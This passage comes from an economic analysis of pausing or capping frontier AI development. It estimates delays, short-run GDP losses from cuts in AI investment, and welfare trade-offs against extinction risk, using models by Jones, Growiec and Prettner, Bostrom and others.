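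The rules that follow a pause can cause a longer delay than the pause itself. One option from the AI Futures Project is to stop frontier development briefly, then restart it with minimum shares of computing power reserved for other uses. In its example, 70 percent goes to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for improving capabilities. Gan models a slightly looser version that leaves 7.7 percent, compared with 50 percent at full speed. In his model, a 12-month pause alone causes a delay of 5.2 months. The rules alone stretch the 18 months to 30, a delay of 12 months, and adding the pause before the rules brings the total to 32.8 months, a delay of 14.8.

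The pause does not account for all 14.8 months. McCluskey's $112 trillion also covers more than the pause, because it includes the cost of a decade of regulation. Some of that cost belongs in the estimate if a pause makes permanent rules more likely, but none of it does if governments would have adopted the same rules anyway.

Customers' losses also depend on how a company uses its extra chips afterwards. In Gan's plan that starts with a year of safety research alone, the original development path later takes only an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half. Putting all the rest into safety research produces the 13 percent loss of service value over five years. If most of it goes to customers instead, they lose 4.7 percent. Either way, the company recovers none of the lost year, because it chooses to develop at the original pace.

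### Pauses that end early

A pause may not last as long as planned, partly because computing power keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If only the leader pauses, the follower catches up after 12 months and can then move ahead, though with nobody ahead to learn from. A two-year pause by the leader alone would therefore hold up the world's most advanced AI for about one year.

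If both countries pause, each must worry that the other will secretly restart. The follower's stock of chips keeps growing, so the time it would need to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. This leaves the leader less time to respond, and both countries have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

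These dates depend on assumed values for what each country gains and spends, so they aren't forecasts. But they suggest that an announced two-year pause could end early, before the full loss of output had built up. The chips that make a pause hard to sustain also speed up progress after it, so a pause that ended this way would probably be followed by a good deal of catch-up.

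## Short-run losses in investment, share prices and demand

A data centre adds to GDP while people build and equip it, and again later if the AI it runs makes work more productive. The estimates so far mostly concern the later gain. A pause that abruptly ended much of the building could cause a separate loss within months, as builders and suppliers lost orders, share prices fell, households spent less and lenders grew cautious. Most of that loss would fade as people found other work and investors put their money elsewhere. Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), similarly describes the AI boom in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* as a boost to demand now and a possible boost to supply later, which could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade.

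### How much of US growth comes from AI investment

A category of spending adds to GDP growth according to its size and how fast it grows:

contribution ≈ share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × real growth during the quarter

Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8.3 percent in the quarter. If that category made up 1 percent of GDP, it would have added about a third of a percentage point to annualized GDP growth (1 percent × 8.3 percent × 4, where the 4 converts a quarterly rate to a yearly one).

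The national accounts have no line for AI, so anyone using this formula has to choose which categories to count. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), adds up software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and peripherals. Some of this is unrelated to AI, such as office laptops and power lines to ordinary factories. The note leaves out communication equipment, although some of it goes into data centres.

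They also have to subtract imports, because GDP measures only what a country produces itself:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company pays $30,000 for a chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000 and US GDP doesn't change. The wages of the electricians who install the chip do add to GDP. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) explain in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that the boom draws in a lot of foreign equipment because each generation is cheaper and more powerful than the last, and firms have to keep buying to get the benefit. Because trade statistics don't show whether an imported computer went to a business or a household, Soto and colleagues count only part of the trade in computers and parts, using capital goods' share of all trade in capital and consumer goods.

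By their method, AI investment contributed 0.73 of the economy's 2.1 percentage points of growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about 35 percent, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That figure is after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Without the subtraction, the contribution would have been about 1.2 points, more than half of all growth.

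By the third quarter the net contribution was probably much smaller. The economist Menzie Chinn finds in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that computer and software investment added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. His calculation doesn't separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly American work, so the net contribution was likely above zero. Selling AI abroad does little to offset the chip imports. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, puts US exports of computer services, including AI subscriptions sold abroad, at about $22 billion a year and imports of them at $19 billion.

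Much of the disagreement over how much AI added to US growth in 2025 also comes from how estimates treat imports. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports estimates ranging from 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year, by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, to "basically zero" for the whole year, by Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs. Furman's figure counts investment in information equipment and software without subtracting imports. A more recent estimate by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026), is close to the Federal Reserve staff's figure before they subtract imports.

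These numbers measure how much the *increase* in AI spending added to growth, not the loss from a halt. If spending stayed at its present level, it would add nothing to growth, but the same people would still have work. If it stopped, the economy would lose all of that spending, which is far larger than the increase. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects US spending on data centres and related infrastructure to exceed $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in The Wall Street Journal.

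### Scenarios for an AI investment downturn

EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) summarises several analyses that the consultancy Capital Economics published in November 2026. Neil Shearing, its chief economist, estimates that a pullback could take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth. His colleague Stephen Brown expects no recession as long as demand for AI services stays firm. Data centres take a long time to build, so developers would probably finish the ones they have started. Much of the hardware comes from abroad, and technology companies have hired few people during the boom, so they have fewer jobs to cut.

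A rough formula shows how an estimate of this size can arise:

short-run loss ≈ (fall in AI investment − fall in AI imports) × multiplier − output from new uses

The multiplier accounts for further cuts in spending by people who lose income. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI investment falls by $200 billion and half of that would have gone on imports. Demand for American output then falls by $100 billion, or $150 billion with a multiplier of 1.5. If the workers and suppliers no longer needed for AI produce $50 billion of something else, the net loss is $100 billion, about 0.3 percent of US GDP. The loss from a complete halt would be several times larger. Econbrowser suggests that the multiplier may be small for equipment, but not for the construction of data centres and power stations.

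The other half of the $200 billion is lost sales for foreign suppliers, and Shearing expects Taiwan and Korea to suffer more of the damage. 凤凰网 reports that Korean exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier. Europe has less to lose directly. Capital Economics estimates that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percent to GDP in Britain and the euro area over the past year.

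Georgieva warned in October that a slowdown "would be felt across the world", according to AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026). AFP also reported an IMF projection that a decline in AI investment could lower world GDP by 0.4 percent by 2028. 凤凰网 gives a much larger figure from the scenarios in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). In the worst of them, AI or its profits disappoint, investors lose confidence and share prices plunge. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech Driven Boom* (2026) describes an older IMF scenario with a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit.

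| Scenario | What happens | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics, November 2026 (EconoTimes) | AI investment pulls back | US growth about 0.3 points lower |
| IMF, October 2026 (AFP) | AI investment declines | World GDP 0.4% lower by 2028 |
| IMF, October 2026 (凤凰网) | AI disappoints, shares plunge, US investment and Asian exports fall | World growth in 2028 up to 1.3 points lower |
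| IMF, October 2025 (IMF) | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | World growth 0.4% lower |

The two figures from October 2026 can hardly describe the same event. If growth in 2028 were 1.3 points lower, GDP that year would be well over 0.4 percent lower, unless GDP had been above the main forecast before then. The smaller figure may cover only the drop in investment, while the larger one also includes the loss of confidence. Even the larger figure would not mean a world recession. The IMF expects world growth of 3.4 percent in 2027, and subtracting 1.3 points from a similar rate in 2028 would leave about 2 percent. The IMF stresses that the scenario is not a forecast.

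### Would the workers and money sit idle?

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, responds to a reader's worry that slowing AI would burst the bubble and crash the economy. He thinks people overestimate the loss when they subtract data-centre construction, which makes up a large share of recent growth, and hold the rest of the economy fixed, because the resources now going into AI "would not otherwise sit idle". He expects the last term in the formula above to offset most of the loss.

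Recent data give him some support. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites widespread reports that businesses can't find construction workers, and notes that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. Housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent rate, which Rainey blames on competition from data centres. Many people also think AI borrowing caused most of the past year's rise of about one percentage point in long-term interest rates, though Baker isn't sure. If AI companies stopped bidding for workers, chips and loans, other buyers seem likely to take them.

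But the argument is about where resources eventually end up, and a pause could be sudden, leaving them little time to move. An electrician can move from a data centre to an apartment block fairly quickly if one is being built nearby, but a factory that makes cooling systems for AI chips has to find new products or shrink. The argument is weaker still for Taiwan and Korea, because their chip plants can't be used to build housing in the United States.

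Other people also have to be willing to spend. If falling share prices make households cut back at the same time as AI companies, the apartment developer may cancel its plans too. Central banks can normally respond by lowering interest rates, but with inflation still high they might hesitate, at least until weaker AI spending began to lower it.

The argument could fail worst if a pause disrupts credit. Lenders that lose money on AI may lend less to everybody, and then the freed savings would never reach the developer. Georgieva notes that the largest data-centre companies' share of investment-grade bond issuance has risen from under 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. These companies also invest in AI labs that buy computing from them, so trouble at one firm can spread to its suppliers and owners. But the biggest companies entered the boom with a lot of cash, and Shearing points out that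 bank leverage played a larger part in the housing crisis of the 2000s. Yglesias is probably right about a pause that governments announce well ahead and phase in, but an abrupt pause that also caused a credit crunch could do much more damage than he allows.

### A pause compared with a market-led downturn

In a market-led downturn, investors cut spending because they doubt that customers will pay enough for AI. A pause on training leaves customer demand unchanged, and customers may even buy more if companies sell the computing power freed from training cheaply. Brown's forecast of no recession depends on firm demand for AI services, which seems more likely under a training pause than in a market-led downturn.

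However, chip makers could lose most of their orders even while AI companies' revenue kept rising. Suppose half of all AI chips are being used for training when the pause begins. Companies could switch those chips to serving customers, doubling the computing they sell without buying any more. If customers' use grew by 50 percent a year, the existing chips would be enough for about 20 months. Lower prices would shorten that time by increasing use, and data centers already under construction would still need equipment.

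A pause could also set off a market-led downturn, since investors have lent money and bought shares expecting revenue from models that the pause would delay. Some of that downturn may come without a pause. Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, and the IMF's main forecast assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). A pause starting in 2028 might therefore interrupt much less building than one starting now. The IMF also thinks an AI program running out of control, or a devastating cyberattack, could shake confidence. If governments paused AI after such an event, the event would have caused part of the fall in investment.

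The sell-off in autumn 2026 is a partial test of what happens when AI shares fall. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The index was slightly lower still on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Credit also tightened, with bonds of data-centre companies such as CoreWeave falling, and two Australian data-centre firms postponed their stock market listings.

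So far there is little sign of a sudden stop in spending. Econbrowser notes that US imports of capital goods rose in October, though the early figures don't separate chips from other machinery. Fourth-quarter GDP figures are not out yet, and orders placed months ago would keep equipment arriving for a while even if new orders stopped. The episode is also only loosely comparable to a pause. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. Only the last concern resembles a pause, and nobody had stopped companies from training new models.

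### Lost wealth and lost output

A fall in share prices reduces GDP only if it leads people to change what they do, mainly by spending, investing or lending less. GDP measures what people produce in a given period, and factories and offices can produce as much the day after a crash as they could before it.

The effect on spending could still be larger than the direct loss of AI investment. Bigot and Espic (2026), cited in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, attribute about half of the 2 percent growth in US consumption in 2025 to rising wealth. If wealth had merely stayed flat, consumption would have grown about one percentage point less. Consumption is roughly two thirds of GDP, so GDP growth would have been about 0.7 points lower before allowing for imports, more than twice Shearing's 0.3.

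An actual fall in wealth would cut spending further, but by far less than the fall itself. In McCluskey's pause model, American shares lose about $20 trillion. If households spent 3 cents less a year for every dollar lost (an illustrative figure), their yearly spending would fall by $600 billion, about 2 percent of GDP. The effect on US output would be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares and some of the spending would have gone to imports.

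Adding the $20 trillion to the output that a pause forgoes in later years would also be a mistake, because it would count lost profits twice. Share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect. Suppose new models would have earned a company an extra $10 billion a year indefinitely, and investors discount those profits at 10 percent. The prospect is worth $100 billion today. If a permanent cap rules the models out, the company's shares fall by $100 billion at once because its profits will be $10 billion lower every year. Adding the present value of those yearly losses, also $100 billion, to the fall in share value would give $200 billion for a loss of $100 billion.

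A fall in share prices doesn't directly measure lost output. It leaves out what workers and customers would have gained from better AI, and it includes profits that AI companies would have taken from competitors. Share prices also move with interest rates and investors' mood. A crash followed by a recovery might cause no lasting loss of output, apart from spending that people put off in between.

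That short-run loss of spending can belong in the total, since it is output that idle people and machines could have produced. Whether to add it depends on the long-run estimate. An estimate based on Acemoglu's formula measures only productivity, so the loss from a temporary slump should be added to it. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast GDP itself, so the difference between their forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress may already include some lost data-centre construction. Adding a separate figure for that construction could count it twice.

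## Comparing lost output with lost welfare and reduced risk

Two policies that lower GDP by the same amount can lower welfare (how well off people are) by different amounts. GDP leaves out benefits that nobody pays for, and it counts a dollar of profit the same as a dollar of wages. It also doesn't measure the risk of a catastrophe, which most pauses and caps are meant to reduce.

### Benefits that GDP misses

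Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2026) estimates it for generative AI from a survey that asked American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up all such tools for a month. The average in March 2026 was $124.50, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users. That is well above the revenue from generative AI in the United States, so an estimate of lost AI revenue, like McCluskey's, leaves out most of what consumers gain.

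The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that the surplus had reached $183 billion by July 2026, or about 0.6 percent of US GDP, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The benefit is very uneven. In March, half of users would have given up AI for a month for $11.40 or less.

Nearly all of this value belongs in D, the value of existing capabilities, because the question was about losing every AI tool. A cap would lose only the extra surplus from better models. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average monthly value per user rose by $26.50, or about $31 billion a year for the 98 million people who were already using AI. Some of that increase may have come from users getting better at using AI rather than from better models. From March to July 2026, the value per user fell slightly, and the total grew only because more people used AI. Adding the surplus to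 an estimate of lost GDP would count some benefits twice, since people who use AI at work tend to value it more.

Health gains could be a much larger omission. Suppose better AI led to treatments that prevented one in a hundred American deaths, lowering the average person's yearly risk of dying by about 0.01 percentage points. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). The treatments would then be worth $1,000 per person a year, or about 1.2 percent of GDP. A two-year delay would lose twice that amount, very little of which would show up in GDP.

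The deaths would come well after the pause, though. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that even AI close to human level would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients worldwide. If medical research caught up after a pause, the delay to new treatments would be shorter than the pause.

### Who would have received the income

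In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, while GDP ends up 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. If the economy without AI produces $100, workers receive $60 and capital owners $40. In this scenario, workers receive 45 percent of $132, which is still about $60, while capital owners receive about $73. The income lost through a cap that prevented this scenario would therefore be almost entirely capital owners' income.

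A cap could help office and professional workers, such as accountants, but workers in other jobs, such as electricians, could lose a lot from it. In the scenario, wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and nearly one in five of those workers is unemployed. Wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher.

Extra income is usually worth less to people who already have more. Economists often assume that

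value of an extra dollar = 1 / consumption^θ

where θ is relative risk aversion, which also describes how reluctant people are to gamble with their income. Suppose a cap takes $9,000 from a shareholder who spends $300,000 a year and $1,000 from a worker who spends $30,000. With θ at 1, a dollar is worth a tenth as much to the shareholder as to the worker. The $10,000 loss then reduces welfare by about as much as taking $1,900 from the worker.

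A permanent cap might eventually cost workers more than this suggests. Korinek and colleagues point out that in standard models, people can keep building machines until the return on capital is back to normal, and the gains from higher productivity then go to wages. This happens only if the economy still needs people for some work. Governments could also tax AI profits and distribute the revenue to everyone, in which case a cap would cost everyone something from the start.

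### How much risk extra growth is worth

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long people should keep using a technology that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, which Markus Academy (2023) summarises from a talk he gave, a planner chooses the number of years of AI use that maximises

chance of survival × utility from consumption

Each additional year raises consumption by a growth rate *g* and carries a risk *δ* of extinction. The planner should stop when

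value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = *g* ÷ *δ*

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. A planner would then stop AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Even if a year of life is worth only six times a year's consumption today, the ratio will rise as people get richer, because extra consumption loses value faster than extra life does.

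When θ is 1, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years, by which time consumption has grown about 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33 percent. When θ is 2, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total risk of 4.4 percent. People who agree about the growth and the risk could still disagree by decades about when to cap AI if they use different values of θ.

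The answer changes if AI also reduces mortality. Jones found that fairly large risks can then be worth taking, even for a planner who puts little value on extra income, because lives saved by better medicine can be compared directly with lives lost in a catastrophe, and saving lives doesn't become less valuable as people get richer.

### What a lower risk is worth in output

Jones's 2025 paper takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth

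1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

which is more than the yearly US GDP per head of about $85,000. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year, provided the spending removed the whole risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, although Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

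Spending would remove only part of the risk, so Jones multiplies three numbers:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Here *s* is the share of GDP to spend. The 0.01 means that spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its size, and the 180 is $10 million divided by yearly consumption per person of about $56,000. Jones considers these values cautious. With the central inputs in his full model, the best share is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Over 10 million simulations, the best share averages 8.1 percent, and in a third of them it is zero because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

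A pause can be judged in the same way, since it gives up output to reduce risk. Valued at $100,000 per person, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction is worth about 1.2 years of GDP. The next table shows how much each policy would have to lower the risk to offset its cost at that value. The costs of the pauses are based on growth falling by one percentage point a year, and the cost of the cap is the range from RAND's break-even test.

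| Policy | Cost, in years of GDP | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause, full catch-up | 0.05 | 0.04 percentage points |
| Two-year pause, no catch-up | 0.65 | 0.55 percentage points |
| Permanent cap | 1.2–2.8 | 1.0–2.4 percentage points |

If the danger is ten years away, Jones values a life at about a third less, which raises the required cuts in risk by half. In one of his variants, giving some weight to future generations triples the value of avoiding extinction, which would reduce the required cuts by two-thirds. All these cuts are small compared with many experts' estimates of the risk. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. But the comparison depends on how much of that risk the pause would remove, which the survey didn't cover.

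### Why one threshold is only 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come to a much more cautious conclusion than Jones did in *The AI Dilemma*. Their planner has two options. One is to do without AI that takes over the world's main decisions, in which case consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year with no risk of extinction. The other is to develop it, and then either consumption grows by 30 percent a year or the AI has the wrong goals and everyone dies at once. With a discount rate of 3 percent and θ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner develops the technology only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent.)

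The threshold is low partly because utility has a ceiling when θ is above 1:

utility = (1 − C^(1−θ)) ÷ (θ − 1)

C is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life has no value. With θ at 1.5, utility can never exceed 2, however rich people become. The published thresholds imply that C starts at about 47,000, which puts utility today at 99.5 percent of the ceiling. More wealth can therefore raise utility by less than half a percent, so it is worth only a very small risk of losing everything. Even if wealth became infinite overnight, the threshold would rise to only about 0.36 percent.

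That starting value is hard to defend. If people now consume $47,000 a year, it implies that life loses its value only when consumption falls to $1 a year. It also makes a year of life worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, while Jones's $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years of life, makes it worth about 4.5 times. The last column of the next table shows the thresholds recalculated with Jones's value and everything else unchanged.

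| Relative risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable risk in the paper | With a year of life worth 4.5 times a year's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

Moderate risk aversion therefore produces a threshold below 1 percent only if people today are already almost as well off as anyone could ever be.

But the 20 percent figure may be too high. The $10 million is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks to their own lives, while extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity may rightly fear extinction more than individuals fear their own deaths, because new births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

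Their planner must also choose between developing the technology now and never developing it, so the threshold applies to a permanent cap. A planner who could pause, make AI safer and then continue might want to do so even at a risk well below 0.28 percent, if the economic cost of the pause was low enough.

### The case against waiting

A pause may do little to reduce the risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a delay could leave people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, that very capable AI might have helped prevent. Because catch-up shortens the delay, a pause that reduces output very little may also gain little time for safety research.

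Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to let AI become safer during a pause. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that pausing is the best choice for some settings of the model. The result depends on how much safety improves during the pause, and there is very little evidence about that.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once raises average life expectancy if

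(1 − risk of death) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent. A higher average doesn't make the gamble acceptable, and few people would take a 97 percent chance of immediate death for a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom's later models allow for this reluctance by giving less weight to each additional year of life.

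Bostrom then lets the planner wait for safety research. The best delay is usually less than ten years. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough. If it hardly improves, waiting achieves little, so an early launch is best in the model unless the risk is extremely high. Bostrom suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. This policy differs from pausing frontier training now.

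In his basic model, if the risk is 20 percent, a one-year pause raises life expectancy only if it lowers the risk by at least about 2 percentage points. But the model assumes a constant death rate and 40 remaining years of life, so 2.5 percent of people die each year. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites are only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, and at that rate, lowering the risk by about half a point would be enough. Both thresholds assume that AI would end most deaths as soon as it was launched. If the new treatments took longer to arrive, the pause would do less harm.

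People would also disagree about the timing because they have different amounts to lose. Bostrom expects old, ill or poor people to prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that the paper leaves out the interests of future generations.

A lower discount rate can favour either an earlier launch or more caution. In Bostrom's basic model, it favours an earlier launch, because the centuries of extra life count for more. In Growiec and Prettner's model with θ at 1, lowering the rate from 3 to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable risk from 45 to 88 percent. With θ at 1.5, the same change lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. In this second case, a patient planner gives more weight to the distant future, when even the slow-growing economy would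 be close to the ceiling on utility and rapid growth would add little.

### Learning while slowing down

Slower adoption can also give people time to find out how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman study a technology that could do irreversible harm, where society learns about the danger over time. They find that the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster if no harm appears.

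In a hypothetical example, a technology has a 90 percent chance of bringing $100 billion in benefits and a 10 percent chance of doing $2 trillion of permanent damage. Adopting it immediately has an expected value of minus $110 billion. If waiting a year would reveal which outcome to expect, people could adopt it only in the good case, for an expected gain of $90 billion minus the cost of the delay. If the year revealed nothing, they would bear the cost of the delay and still face the same gamble.

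Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add that people learn about some dangers only by using a technology on a larger scale. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a technology can grow in each period that loosens or tightens as evidence arrives. They prove that this rule gives society the best guaranteed result when regulators don't know what companies have learned or how much those companies stand to gain. A complete freeze would stop people from learning through use. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal from later systems without significant harm.

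They don't specify how fast AI should be allowed to progress, and the cost depends on that. A limit above the speed companies would choose anyway costs nothing. A limit that permanently slowed progress could cost more than a temporary pause, as in the opening example, but it could cost less if regulators raised the limit after reassuring early evidence.
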